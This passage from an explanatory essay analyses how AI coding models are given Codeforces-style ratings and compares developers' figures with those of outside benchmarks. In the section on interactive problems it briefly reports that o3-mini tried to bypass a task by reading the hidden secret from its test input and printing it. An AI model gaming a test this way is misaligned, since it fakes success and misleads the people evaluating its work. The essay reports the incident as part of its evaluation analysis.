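For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. It then added up o3's scores in each contest and found the rank that this total would have earned among the human contestants. Using median scores instead of o3's real solving times removed most of the advantage raoxj had worried about.

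OpenAI then looked for the single rating R that made these ranks most likely, the fitting method described in the first section. It also averaged, so that contests with more participants wouldn't count for more. The most natural reading is that it divided each contest's log-likelihood by the number of opponents n:

L(R) = Σ over contests (1/n) × [Σ ln P(R) for people o3 beat + Σ ln(1 − P(R)) for people who beat o3]

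P(R) is the Elo probability that o3 finishes ahead of a given person. With this weighting, the best fit is the rating at which the average share of opponents o3 is expected to beat equals the average share it actually beat.

Near the top of the scale, small differences in the share of opponents beaten mean large differences in rating. If every opponent were rated 1900, a contestant rated 2724 would be expected to beat 99.1% of them. If o3 had averaged that over 12 contests and beaten 95% in a thirteenth, its overall average would be 98.8%, and its fitted rating would drop by 55 points, to about 2669. The excluded contest could therefore have changed o3's rating noticeably, but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

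OpenAI checked that the method recovered human contestants' known ratings from their contest results. It also predicted people's ratings from the share of problems they solved, and got similar values. These are sensible tests of the calculation, but they can't show whether the assumed solving times were right for o3. OpenAI also gave no margin of error.

### Which problems o3 solved

The 12 contests had 102 problems, and o3 solved 73 of them, or 72%. The table groups them by problem rating. The last column is the number that the Elo formula predicts a person rated 2724 would solve.

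| Problem rating | Problems | Solved by o3 | Expected at 2724 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1500 | 28 | 28 | 28.0 |
| 1600–1900 | 10 | 9 | 10.0 |
| 2000–2300 | 19 | 17 | 18.0 |
| 2400–2600 | 10 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 2700–2900 | 11 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 3000–3500 | 24 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Total | 102 | 73 | 69.2 |

o3 solved eight of the 11 problems rated between 2700 and 2900, as well as one rated 3100, one rated 3300 and one rated 3400. This rules out raoxj's hypothesis that o3 reached its February rating of 2724 by solving easy problems quickly.

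The o3 model missed three problems rated 2000 or below, but two of those ratings are probably wrong. Those two problems, rated 1900 and 2000, each came last in a combined round, immediately after a problem rated 3500. Organisers put the hardest problems at the end, and the site's formula can produce odd ratings when few people attempt a problem. The third problem, also rated 2000, was the second in Codeforces Round 934 for Division 1. That miss is more convincing because o3 solved three harder problems in the same round, including one rated 2800.

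The individual samples were much more uneven. OpenAI had o3 write 1,162 programs for each problem and submitted a few of them. For one problem rated 2700, 91% of the programs were correct. For another, rated 1700, only nine programs were correct, and three submissions failed before one passed. On the missed problem from Round 934, only one program was correct, and it wasn't submitted. This fits the earlier reports of o1 solving very hard problems and failing easy ones. A problem's rating is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it was for o3.

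The third method from the first section, which needs only problem ratings, can be used to check OpenAI's rating against the same results. A person would need a rating of about 2830 to be expected to solve 73 of these problems, or about 2890 without the two doubtful ones. Both figures are above OpenAI's 2724, as expected for a system that had time to attempt every problem.

The problem results can also be used to estimate the missing margin of error. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a paper on a different way of selecting among a model's answers, estimates such a margin by resampling the problems at random, with repeats allowed, and refitting the rating 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the fitted ratings form the interval. For o3's 102 problems, the standard formula for an Elo fit gives a standard error of about 70 points, or a 95% interval of roughly 140 points either way. OpenAI's estimate from ranks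 has a different error, but there is little reason to think it is much smaller. The change from 2727 to 2724 is therefore meaningless. The gap between o1 and o3 is several times larger than the uncertainty, whichever rating one uses for o1.

### The top 200

OpenAI said that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants in the world. To reach this ranking, it compared o3's estimated rating with those on the site's list of active users. It also compared the share of problems o3 solved with the shares solved by people who had entered at least eight of the 12 contests.

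The claim agrees with OpenAI's percentile. In publishing the distribution of Codeforces ratings for 2024, the user 123gjweq2 counted 89,352 people who had competed in the previous six months and had entered at least six contests. If o3 beat 99.8% of them, about 179 would be ahead of it. But near o3's rating of 2724, a modest change in rating moves a contestant past many of the people ahead, so o3's exact place is as uncertain as its rating.

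Comparing solved problems is useful because it doesn't depend on an assumed solving time, but it favors o3, which could work on every problem at once when people couldn't. Even with that advantage, OpenAI acknowledged, o3 was still much weaker than the best human competitors, who solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

### Had o3 seen the problems before?

OpenAI guarded against contamination mainly by using 12 contests that all took place after the cut-off for o3's training data, so the data should have contained neither the problems nor their editorials. For the problems themselves, this is about as much protection as a test on past contests can offer. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI on this, though, because they can't inspect the training data.

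As an additional check, OpenAI ran an embedding search, which turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and looks for close matches. It can find a copied problem even if someone has reworded it. It is less likely to find an older problem with the same solution but a different story, and contest problems often share ideas. But human contestants also learn from old problems, so having seen a similar one isn't cheating in the way that having seen the answer would be.

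The per-problem results show no obvious sign of a leak. The three earliest contests had been online for at least seven months longer than the last one, which gave people more time to copy and discuss their problems. If this material had entered the training data, o3 should have done better on the older contests. It solved 21 of the 28 problems (75%) in the first three contests and 19 of the 25 (76%) in the last three. This is only weak evidence against a leak, because the numbers are small and the contests differ in difficulty. The low success rates on some easy problems also count against memorisation, for the same reason as in the AlphaCode 2 dispute.

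OpenAI described the cut-off only for o3. Its September announcement of o1 did not name the contests behind the model's 1673 rating or mention any check for contamination, so contestants who asked at the time whether o1 had seen the editorials could not compare the contest dates with the cut-off.

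## How much do submission limits, time and computing power change the result?

A system's place in a simulated contest depends on the test conditions as well as on the problems it can solve. Evaluators decide how many programs it may submit, when its answers arrive, how much hardware it gets and what feedback it gets from the judge. For many of these choices, published results compare the same system under two sets of conditions, which shows how much the choice matters.

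### Ten submissions per problem

Codeforces contest rules penalize wrong submissions but don't limit their number. Contestants lose points for a wrong submission only if they later solve the problem, and a solved problem always earns at least 30% of its initial points. For example, a contestant who solves a 500-point problem after 110 minutes gets 280 points if the first submission is correct. Three wrong submissions reduce the score to the minimum of 150, and any more don't reduce it further. In ICPC-style rounds, wrong submissions matter only for breaking ties.

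Being allowed many submissions helps people little because they have to write every new program themselves. AlphaCode often had thousands of candidates left after filtering and could have submitted them one after another until one passed. The team's limit of 10 submissions stood in for the penalties and lack of time that hold people back. Some contests do limit submissions. IOI 2025's *Contest Rules* allow at most 50 per task and, for most of the round, only one per minute.

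Li and colleagues also tested AlphaCode without the submission limit. The share of entrants it beat rose from 45.7% to 51.2%, and the average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8. But the 45.7% is an average of three runs, and the 51.2% leaves out the first run, which was the worst. In the last two runs AlphaCode beat 48.7% of entrants with the limit, so removing it added only 2.5 percentage points.

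Without the limit, AlphaCode produced 42 accepted solutions in those two runs instead of 35. The seven extra solutions took 1,125 submissions, including 360 for one problem rated 900, while the other 35 took 85 in total. The clearest gain was in contest 1618. In the last run, AlphaCode solved a problem rated 800 there on its 15th submission, and this alone raised the share of entrants it beat from 38% to 65%.

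Going from one submission to ten has a much larger effect. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, without letting it run code. At medium reasoning effort, its rating was 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. The extra attempts helped only on easy and medium problems, and the model still solved none rated above 3000. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal for running code. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suspect that the terminal explains most of the remaining gap of about 400 points, but the two tests may have differed in other ways, such as the contests and the reasoning effort.

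### The order of the submissions

When a tester generates several programs independently, someone has to choose the order in which to submit them. If one program out of eight is correct, it could come first and cost nothing, or last and cost 350 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, charges the expected penalty instead. If c of the N programs are correct and the order is random, the expected number of wrong submissions before the first correct one is

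(N − c) / (c + 1)

because the correct programs divide the wrong ones into c + 1 groups of equal expected size. For one correct program in eight this gives 3.5 wrong submissions, or a loss of 175 points.

*When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the best and worst submission orders for five models in eight contests. The largest difference in rating was 394 points, for a Qwen model in one Division 2 round. The average difference was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it grew from 17 points with three programs per problem to 70 with nine.

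Chance had a bigger effect in the same study. With the order fixed, the model MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 over the eight contests in one run and 1483 in another. A gap of one or two hundred points between two short evaluations may therefore be due to chance alone, even if their rules differed.

### When the answers arrive

Time mattered more than the submission limit for AlphaCode. Li and colleagues recalculated its place with the smallest and largest possible time penalties, without changing which problems it had solved. It beat 51.6% of entrants with the smallest penalties and 22.8% with the largest. In contest 1608, where it solved one easy problem, the figures were 56% and 4%, because about half of the entrants finished between those two scores. AlphaCode's published result is close to the best case because it solved most of its easy problems early, as people do. A slower cluster would have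 moved the result towards the worst case.

Later evaluations have treated time in different ways. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark built on Codeforces problems, assumes that models submit within the first minute, so they lose points for wrong submissions but not for time. Google DeepMind had AlphaCode 2 finish its last problem at the two-hour mark. raoxj's calculation showed that this choice can change a rating by several hundred points in Division 1 rounds.

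As a compromise, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of human solvers with the same number of failed submissions. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that o3's real times would have given it a higher rating. A system can attempt every problem at once and generate all its samples in parallel. On a large enough cluster, it then needs only slightly longer to answer than its slowest sample takes.

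The scoring formula supports this argument. Suppose o3's slowest sample takes 20 minutes. If the median solver of an easy 500-point problem needs 5 minutes, that person gets 490 points and o3 would get 460, so o3 would lose 30 points if scored on its real time. But people reach the hard problems late. If the median solver of a 2,500-point problem finishes after 100 minutes, that solution earns 1,500 points and o3's would earn 2,300. This 800-point gain is far larger than the losses on several easy problems.

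However, the argument depends on the size of the cluster. The 12 test contests had an average of 8.5 problems each, and o3 wrote 1,162 samples per problem, so running all the samples for a contest in parallel means running about 9,900 at once. A cluster that could run only a quarter of them at a time could take 80 minutes instead of 20, and most of the advantage would disappear. OpenAI said that o3 was fast compared with people in practice, but it did not publish the thinking times or the higher rating. Its claim is plausible for a company with a very large cluster but may not hold for anyone else.

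The median rule is also hard to apply when few people solved a problem after the same number of failures as the model. On one problem rated 2600, o3 failed eight times before it succeeded, and very few people solve such a problem after exactly eight failures. OpenAI didn't explain what it did when this group was tiny or empty.

Another option is to time the system with a real clock. *Solvita* (2026), a paper on an agent-based programming system, describes tests in which the system attempted each round in a single session of the official length. Anything it solved later counted as unsolved. With this method, evaluators don't have to invent submission times, but the result depends on how fast the model's servers were that day.

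### Hardware and the choice of samples

AlphaCode's 7,500 chips provided 15,000 chip-hours in a two-hour contest. The number of samples they generated had a modest effect on how many problems it solved. On a separate set of contest problems, Li and colleagues found that their largest model with clustering solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Cutting the samples from a million to 100,000 therefore lowered the solve rate by only 2.4 percentage points. With a tenth of the chips, AlphaCode would also have found its answers later.

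For o1-ioi, the choice of which samples to submit mattered more than the extra training. The training raised o1's rating by 134 points, to 1807. Discarding every program that failed the examples in the problem statement added another 285, for a rating of 2092. The rest of the selection step, which grouped programs by their outputs as AlphaCode did and scored them with a learned function, added 122. Contestants can also check their programs on the examples before submitting, so 2092 is a fairer starting point than 1807 for comparing the model with people.

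OpenAI used a simpler method for o3, a learned scoring function that ranked the samples. Its effect is clearest on a problem rated 2300 from the contest Good Bye 2023. Only six of o3's 1,162 samples were correct. The chance that ten random picks include at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − 10/1162)⁶ ≈ 0.05

but the top-ranked program was correct, which would happen by luck about once in 200 attempts.

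The same calculation for all 102 problems shows how much the ranking and the ten submissions each contributed. Each rating in the table is the one at which the Elo formula predicts a person would solve the same number of problems. The ratings ignore time and penalties, so they can be compared with one another but not with OpenAI's 2724.

| How o3's programs are chosen | Solved with one submission | Solved with up to ten |
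|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.6 (about 2110) | 61.8 (about 2530) |
| By learned ranking | 62 (about 2530) | 73 (about 2830) |

Submitting one program chosen by the ranking worked as well as submitting ten chosen at random. Together, the ranking and the extra submissions add about 700 points. Someone who asks o3 for a single program gets the result in the top left cell, so OpenAI's rating describes a much stronger system than the one they are using.

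### Longer reasoning and running code

Models can also use more computing power by reasoning longer for each answer. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives ratings at three levels of reasoning effort for two models whose weights OpenAI released.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no tools | 1595 | 2205 | 2463 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with tools | 1653 | 2365 | 2622 |
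| gpt-oss-20b, no tools | 1366 | 1998 | 2230 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with tools | 1251 | 2064 | 2516 |

The effort setting changes the larger model's rating by 868 points without tools, more than any other choice in this section. The smaller model at high effort also beats the larger one at medium effort. OpenAI (2025) reported the same pattern for o3-mini. The model's rating rose with every level of effort, reaching 2073 at the highest, and at medium effort the model was about as good as o1. Reasoning for longer takes more time, but that time doesn't count against the system when submission times are assigned in advance. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting.

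Tools help less, adding between 58 and 160 points for the larger model and up to 286 for the smaller one, although the smaller model did worse with them at low effort. Being able to run code doesn't give a system an advantage over human contestants, who also compile and test their programs before submitting. *LiveCodeBench Pro* compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini, which couldn't run its programs first, with 125 from people of similar strength, who could. It found that 45 more of o3-mini's submissions failed the examples printed in the problem statement.

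### Hidden tests, pretests and hacking

AlphaCode and o3 also got better feedback than people do, because they received results from the full set of tests instead of the pretests. According to Mirzayanov's rules for Codeforces, pretests typically consist of two to ten tests and leave out the largest inputs and unusual cases.

This can only have helped on problems that a system solved after a failed submission, which account for 17 of AlphaCode's 50 accepted solutions within the limit and 11 of o3's 73. If o3's first failed submission on each of those 11 problems had passed the pretests, and o3 had then submitted nothing more for them, it would have solved only the 62 problems it got right on the first submission. Its estimated rating would then fall from about 2830 to 2530. The real effect must be much smaller, because most wrong programs fail the pretests too. djm03178 notes that pretests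 have become strong in recent years and that ICPC-style rounds don't have them. OpenAI couldn't measure the effect because its data didn't show which tests were pretests.

Neither simulation included hacking, in which contestants earn points by breaking other people's programs. This put AlphaCode and o3 at a disadvantage, since some of the people they were compared with had earned points this way. It also helped them, because nobody could hack their programs. A person whose program is hacked during a round loses time and is penalized for resubmitting, or loses all the points for the problem if they have locked it. Li and colleagues thought the omission unimportant because hacking generally plays a small part and happens only in some contests. That seems reasonable, but nobody measured the effect.

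### Is equal time an equal test?

Even if a simulated contest is timed perfectly, the time limit holds back people much more than AI systems. Time is the main thing that limits people in a contest, and many of them could solve far more of the problems in a week than in two hours. About 130 people, for example, solved the problem rated 3700 only after its contest had ended. In the same two hours, AlphaCode could use 15,000 chip-hours, and o3 could work on thousands of attempts at once. A person and a system with the same rating may therefore differ greatly in what they can work out.

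There is good evidence that more computing power doesn't help an AI system that lacks the necessary idea. On 23 of the 102 problems in o3's test, none of its 1,162 samples was correct, and the best human contestants still solved a larger share of the problems they faced. But this doesn't show that people would gain little from having a week, and the problem rated 3700 suggests that some would gain a lot.

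AlphaCode's results without a submission limit are a poor answer to the objection. Removing the limit improved its place by only 2.5 percentage points, but the extra submissions came from samples it had already written, whereas a person with more time can think of a new approach.

A better reply is that speed is part of the skill. Contests have always rewarded people who think and type quickly, and nobody adjusts their ratings for it. Anyone who wants to know whether a system would beat a given person in a two-hour round should give both two hours, whatever hardware the system uses. Elapsed time also matters to someone who needs a working program today.

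This reply justifies claims about contest places, but not the claim that a system rated 2700 reasons as well as a person rated 2700. Testing that would require giving rated contestants the same problems without a time limit and comparing their results with the system's, which none of these evaluations did.

### The size of each effect

The table lists the conditions that differ from a human contestant's or that evaluators had to choose. Effects measured on different systems can't be added together, and most come from a single experiment.

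| Condition | Effect on the system's result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 submissions, which Codeforces doesn't have | Lowers it | AlphaCode: 2.5 percentage points |
| Ten submissions instead of one | Raises it | o4-mini: 541 points; o3: about 300 with ranking, 400 without |
| Order of independent submissions | Either way | Up to 394 points in one contest; average of 17 to 70 for DeepSeek v3.1 |
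| Assumed submission times | Either way | AlphaCode: beats between 22.8% and 51.6% of entrants |
| Median human score instead of real parallel timing | Probably lowers it | o3: no published figure |
| Selection among many samples | Raises it | o1-ioi: 407 points; o3: about 300 |
| High instead of low reasoning effort | Raises it | gpt-oss-120b: 868 points without tools |
| No tools for running code | Usually lowers it | gpt-oss-120b: 58 to 160 points |
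| Full tests instead of pretests | Raises it | o3: at most 11 problems, or about 300 points |
| No hacking | Unclear | Not measured |

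## Do outside testers find the same ratings?

Outside testers have usually found lower ratings than the models' developers reported, but the difference ranges from almost nothing to about 600 points. Most of the evidence comes from three tests published in 2025, CodeElo, LiveCodeBench Pro and LiveOIBench. None of their main results come from models that could run code, and most are based on one to eight attempts per problem, while OpenAI allowed o3 ten.

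### CodeElo and the real judge

In January 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published CodeElo, a benchmark built from problems in Codeforces contests held between May and November 2024. The team submitted up to eight programs per problem from each model to the site's own judge, so the models faced the same hidden tests as human contestants.

Using the real tests matters because good substitutes are hard to write. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 30,000 correct and incorrect human solutions to olympiad and university contest problems. Tests from its automatic system rejected 89.9% of the incorrect solutions, and human experts had to write more tests to catch the rest. A tester who used only the automatic tests would have marked some of the models' wrong programs as correct. But Wang and colleagues object to using the Codeforces judge, because the site forbids crawlers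 on its judging interface and limits how often anyone can submit. Both rules make a test like CodeElo hard to repeat.

CodeElo gives a model a separate rating for each contest and averages them. If the model comes in at rank m against people with ratings r₁, r₂ and so on, its rating for that contest is the r that solves

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

This is the expected-rank formula without the 1 that Codeforces adds. It therefore gives a winner a finite rating, but that rating depends heavily on the number of opponents. Against 1,000 opponents who are all rated 1500, tenth place gives 2298, second place 2579 and first place 2700. First place against 10,000 such opponents gives 3100. The size of the field hardly mattered for the models of early 2025, which finished much lower. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a newer language model, warned that the best models do so well in Division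 2 contests that ratings calculated this way may be outliers.

Only two of the 33 models in CodeElo had ratings above 1000. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, got 1578, and QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's own reasoning model, got 1261. The third-best model got 710, the median was 315 and the lowest rating was 21. Under the Elo formula, a person rated 315 would solve about one in 17 of the easiest Codeforces problems, which are rated 800.

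OpenAI had rated o1-mini at 1650, only 72 points above CodeElo's figure. CodeElo allowed two fewer submissions but assumed that models answer within the first minute, which should raise a rating. The close agreement is good evidence that OpenAI's method wasn't greatly inflating ratings in 2024.

### LiveCodeBench Pro and the estimate from problem ratings

LiveCodeBench Pro, published in June 2025, collected 584 problems, mostly from Codeforces, as the contests took place. Its team included medallists from international olympiads. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues describe a more formal version of the third method from the first section, which rates a model using the official ratings of the problems it attempts and doesn't use contest standings.

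Let dᵢ be the rating of problem i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't. By the Elo formula, the probability that a model rated r solves the problem is

πᵢ(r) = 1 / (1 + 10^((dᵢ − r)/400))

The best estimate is the r that maximises

L(r) = Σ [yᵢ ln πᵢ(r) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − πᵢ(r))] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

The sum is the log-likelihood of the results. The last term is a Gaussian prior, an assumption made before the test that the rating is probably near μ, give or take σ. Setting the slope of L to zero gives

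problems solved − problems expected = 173.7 × (r − μ) / σ²

where 173.7 is 400 / ln 10. Without the prior, the right side is zero, and the estimate is the same as in the simpler method.

Suppose a model attempts five problems, rated 1200, 1600, 2000, 2400 and 2800, and solves the first three. Its estimated rating is about 2200 without a prior. With a prior centred on 1500 and a standard deviation of 500, it is about 2050, because five results are too few to outweigh the prior. If the model attempted ten problems at each level and solved all those rated 2000 or below and none of the others, the prior would lower the estimate by only about 20 points. The prior also keeps the estimate finite when a model solves every problem. For a model that solved all five, the estimate would be about 2690 rather than infinite.

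The curvature of L at its peak gives the standard error of the rating. For the model that solved three of five problems, it is about 230 points, so the test would barely distinguish an Expert from a Grandmaster.

Adjusting for difficulty is most useful when comparing topics. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, solved 75% of the problems on "two pointers", a simple technique for scanning a list, but 37% of those on segment trees, a more advanced data structure. The segment tree problems were harder, with an average rating of 2629, compared with 1777 for two pointers. After adjustment, the model's rating was higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

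Zheng, Cheng and colleagues also call their method neutral on speed, and estimate that assuming instant answers gives a model 200 to 300 extra points. Their formula ignores the model's answering time, but the problem ratings come from people who were short of time, so the method isn't entirely neutral.

### Ratings that don't follow from the formula

The table gives results for some of the models, with one attempt per problem. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, and medium problems from 2000 to 3000. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/71, which suggests that each of these two groups had 71 problems. The third column gives the number of problems each model solved, calculated from that figure.

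| Model | Easy / medium solved | Total solved | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 83.1% / 53.5% | 97 | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% / 25.4% | 68 | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% / 16.9% | 67 | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% / 9.9% | 47 | 1442 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.2% / 5.6% | 24 | 1006 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | 32.4% / 5.6% | 27 | 984 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% / 0% | 7 | 592 |

No model solved any of the hard problems, those rated above 3000.

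When models attempt the same problems, the formula's estimate depends only on how many they solve, so a model that solves more should have a higher rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one more problem than o3-mini, which should be worth roughly 15 points, but its rating is 215 points higher. GPT-4.1 mini solved three fewer than DeepSeek V3 but has a higher rating. The published ratings therefore can't come from applying this formula to these problems. They may be based on a different selection of problems, or on comparisons with human contestants, as described in the caption of the results table. The percentages are easier to interpret than the ratings.

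The ratings also depended on which contests were used. At high effort, o4-mini was rated 2235 on Educational rounds and 1840 on rounds that combined both divisions. Its rating fell over time, from above 2300 to about 1900 in the latest contests. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that, to limit cheating, organisers had begun to choose problems that are hard for AI models, although the style of contests may simply have changed.

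### What the medallists found

The medallists labelled each problem by topic and by the kind of thinking it needs. Models did best where a known technique or a systematic derivation leads to the answer. At high effort, o4-mini rated above 2400, the Grandmaster threshold, in three topics: combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the answers to smaller versions of the problem. Most models rated below 1500 in game theory, greedy algorithms and other topics that depend on noticing something unexpected. People's ratings varied less across topics.

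In *Colouring Game*, one of the medallists' examples, two players take turns painting pairs of cells in a row of red and blue cells, and the program must work out who wins. A contestant can calculate the values of short rows by brute force and notice that they eventually repeat every 34 cells. With that observation, the program takes fewer than 20 lines. A model that can't run code has no practical way to calculate those values, so some of the weakness in these topics may come from the lack of tools.

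In the medallists' comparison of failed programs, o3-mini made 34 more errors than people in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in implementing them. Its programs almost never crashed, and all the mistakes in input and output format came from people. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues conclude that models write reliable code but reason less well than people. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because people, unlike o3-mini, could run their programs on the examples before submitting them. A person with a wrong idea often discovers it that way and never submits the program, whereas o3-mini had to submit whatever it wrote.

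The models did especially badly on interactive problems, where o4-mini was rated only around 1500 even at high effort. When contestants hack a solution to an interactive problem, the test file often contains the secret that the program is supposed to find through queries. On one such problem, o3-mini at high effort tried to bypass the task by writing a program that looked for the secret in its input and printed it if it was there. This would fail in a real contest, where the input doesn't include the secret.

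### The zero on hard problems

The best AI systems can now solve hard problems, although the finding that drew most attention in 2025 was that every model scored 0% on them. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro work on a problem together. It solved 218 of 222 problems from 52 Codeforces contests. Of the 222, 34 were rated 3200 or higher, and the system solved at least 30 of those, because it failed only four problems in total. Without running code, it solved 213 problems, including at least 25 of the 34.

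This system uses far more computing power than a single attempt by one model, but single models have also improved. Codesota, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists LiveCodeBench Pro ratings of 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is 771 points above the best in the 2025 paper. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) tested several models on the benchmark under identical conditions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 78.2% of the problems with one program per problem. Going by its 2025 results, o4-mini could have matched that only if more than four-fifths of the problems were easy.

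The newer results aren't divided by topic, so it's harder to tell whether the general point about observation and case analysis still holds. But a system that solves at least 30 of 34 problems rated 3200 or more can't have a serious weakness in any common type of problem.

The newer ratings are also becoming less precise, because when a system fails only a handful of problems, each of them can move the estimate by dozens of points. Running code helped *Stellar Colosseum* solve five more problems, which raised its rating from 3918 to 4263.

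### Percentiles against olympiad contestants

*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, October 2025) compares models with contestants at informatics olympiads, which are programming competitions for school students, instead of using Codeforces standings. It contains 403 problems from 72 contests at 14 olympiads. These contests give partial credit for solving restricted versions of a problem, and organisers often publish the complete tests and everyone's scores. The team generated eight programs per problem with each model and kept the one with the highest score. They then added up each model's points and calculated the share of contestants it beat.

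GPT-5 did best, beating an average of 81.8% of contestants. Its score would have earned a gold medal in half of the contests, and Zou and colleagues gave it a rating of 2414. It beat 97% of contestants in the easiest quarter of the contests and 74% in the hardest quarter.

Calculating a percentile from olympiad scores doesn't require inventing submission times, because those scores usually don't depend on speed. It also doesn't require problem ratings or a formula for turning ranks into ratings. Because the tests are official and public, anyone can repeat the evaluation without sending programs to Codeforces.

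The percentile still depends on who entered. Among the contestants whom the team could match to Codeforces accounts, the median rating was 2116 at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and 1422 in the qualifying round of Russia's 2023 Open Olympiad, so beating half of the field means something quite different in each. The percentile covers at most 46 of the 72 contests, because only those have human results. The medal counts cover all 72, but for the lower divisions of the USA Computing Olympiad, a "gold medal" means a score high enough for promotion to the next division.

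The score also comes from whichever of the eight programs does best on the hidden tests. This is fair for contests that allow many submissions, like IOI 2025, but generous to the models for contests that give less feedback. And as in the simulated Codeforces contests, the models could work on each problem separately.

Contamination probably had little effect. The models did no worse on problems published after their training data ended, and GPT-5's accepted programs had little in common with the official solutions.

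In LiveOIBench, GPT-5 solved only 47% of dynamic programming problems but 72% of those that mainly require careful coding. These results seem to contradict the medallists, and Zou and colleagues name dynamic programming as a weakness, but the success rates are not adjusted for difficulty. In LiveCodeBench Pro, the average dynamic programming problem was rated 2431 and the average coding problem 2057, so we would expect people to have a lower success rate on dynamic programming too.

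### Can the hardest solved problem stand in for a rating?

Judging a model by the hardest problem it has solved can overestimate or underestimate its ability. People often do this, and it is convenient because it requires no standings or calculation.

It can underestimate a fast contestant. In the seven rounds with published problem ratings that raoxj examined, a nearly instant solver needed no problem rated above 2100 to 2500, depending on the round, for a performance of 2727, and could fail the hardest of the needed problems some of the time. In the two rounds below, the problem before that one was much easier.

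| Round | Last two problems needed | Chance of solving the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Round 980, Division 1 | 1700 and 2400 | 69% |
| CodeTon Round 9, combined | 1700 and 2200 | 72% |

Adding one wrong submission per problem didn't change which problems were needed. It only raised the required chance of solving the last of them, from 69% to 79% in Round 980. Estimating this system's rating from the hardest problem it solved would therefore give a figure 200 to 600 points too low.

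Judging a system by the hardest problem it has solved more often gives too high a rating, because each extra attempt raises the chance of solving a very hard problem. A person rated 2000 has a 1 in 101 chance of solving a problem rated 2800, but a 39% chance of solving at least one of 50 such problems. AlphaCode 2 solved a problem rated 3200 when its reconstructed rating was about 1650, and o3 solved one rated 3400 with a rating of 2724. A better quick guide is the difficulty at which a system solves about half of the problems.

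### Which differences have an explanation?

The table compares ratings from the makers of seven models with those from outside tests. The number of attempts is the outside tester's.

| Model | Maker's rating | Outside rating | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1650 | 1578 | CodeElo, up to eight attempts |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2073 | 2088 | LiveOIBench, best of eight |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 592 | LiveCodeBench Pro, one attempt |
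| o4-mini, high effort | 2719 | 2116 | LiveCodeBench Pro, one attempt |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 2463 | 2205 | LiveOIBench, best of eight |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 2230 | 2020 | LiveOIBench, best of eight |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2029 | 1617 | LiveOIBench, best of eight |

The number of attempts explains much of the difference for GPT-4o and o4-mini, since OpenAI allowed both models several attempts. At medium effort, o4-mini gained 541 points from ten attempts, which would account for most of the 603-point difference in the table.

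Tools probably explain the rest of o4-mini's difference, but their effect is probably smaller than Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest. A model with a terminal can catch compilation errors, compare its program with a slow but reliable one on random inputs, and look for patterns in small cases. The team based its estimate of the effect on ten attempts at medium effort, while OpenAI used high effort. With a single attempt, the rating was 323 points higher at high effort than at medium. For the gpt-oss models, tools added only 159 and 286 points at high effort.

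The programming language can also affect the score. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 83.5% of a set of Division 2 problems in C++ but 74.1% in Python.

Neither the number of attempts nor the use of tools can easily explain the differences for the gpt-oss models. Both ratings come from tests without tools at the same effort setting, and counting the best of eight attempts is generous. One possible cause is the human ratings used in LiveOIBench. When a student had no Codeforces rating for the year of the contest, Zou and colleagues used the latest earlier one. This would underrate students who were improving quickly, as well as any model that finished level with them. But it should have affected o3-mini too, and that model's two ratings are within 15 points of each other.

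DeepSeek R1 has the largest unexplained difference between its developer's rating and those from outside testers. LiveOIBench allowed it eight attempts and still rated it 412 points below DeepSeek's figure. LiveCodeBench Pro rated it 1442 with one attempt, and no higher than 1522 on any type of contest.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues cite recent reports whose ratings for the same version of a model differed by nearly 500 points, and they found that the choice of contests alone can change a rating considerably. Without the list of contests and the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether a difference of 200 or 300 points comes from the model or from the test.

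## Which humans do the percentiles count?

AlphaCode's estimated rating of 1238 was higher than the ratings of 72% of the people DeepMind counted. OpenAI's o1-preview had a slightly higher estimated rating, 1258, but this was above the ratings of only 62% of the people OpenAI counted. The two companies compared nearly the same rating with different groups of people, so a percentile means little unless the reader knows who was counted.

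### The groups and who joins them

| Group | How someone gets into it | AI system compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants to one contest | Submits at least one program that day | AlphaCode, 46% |
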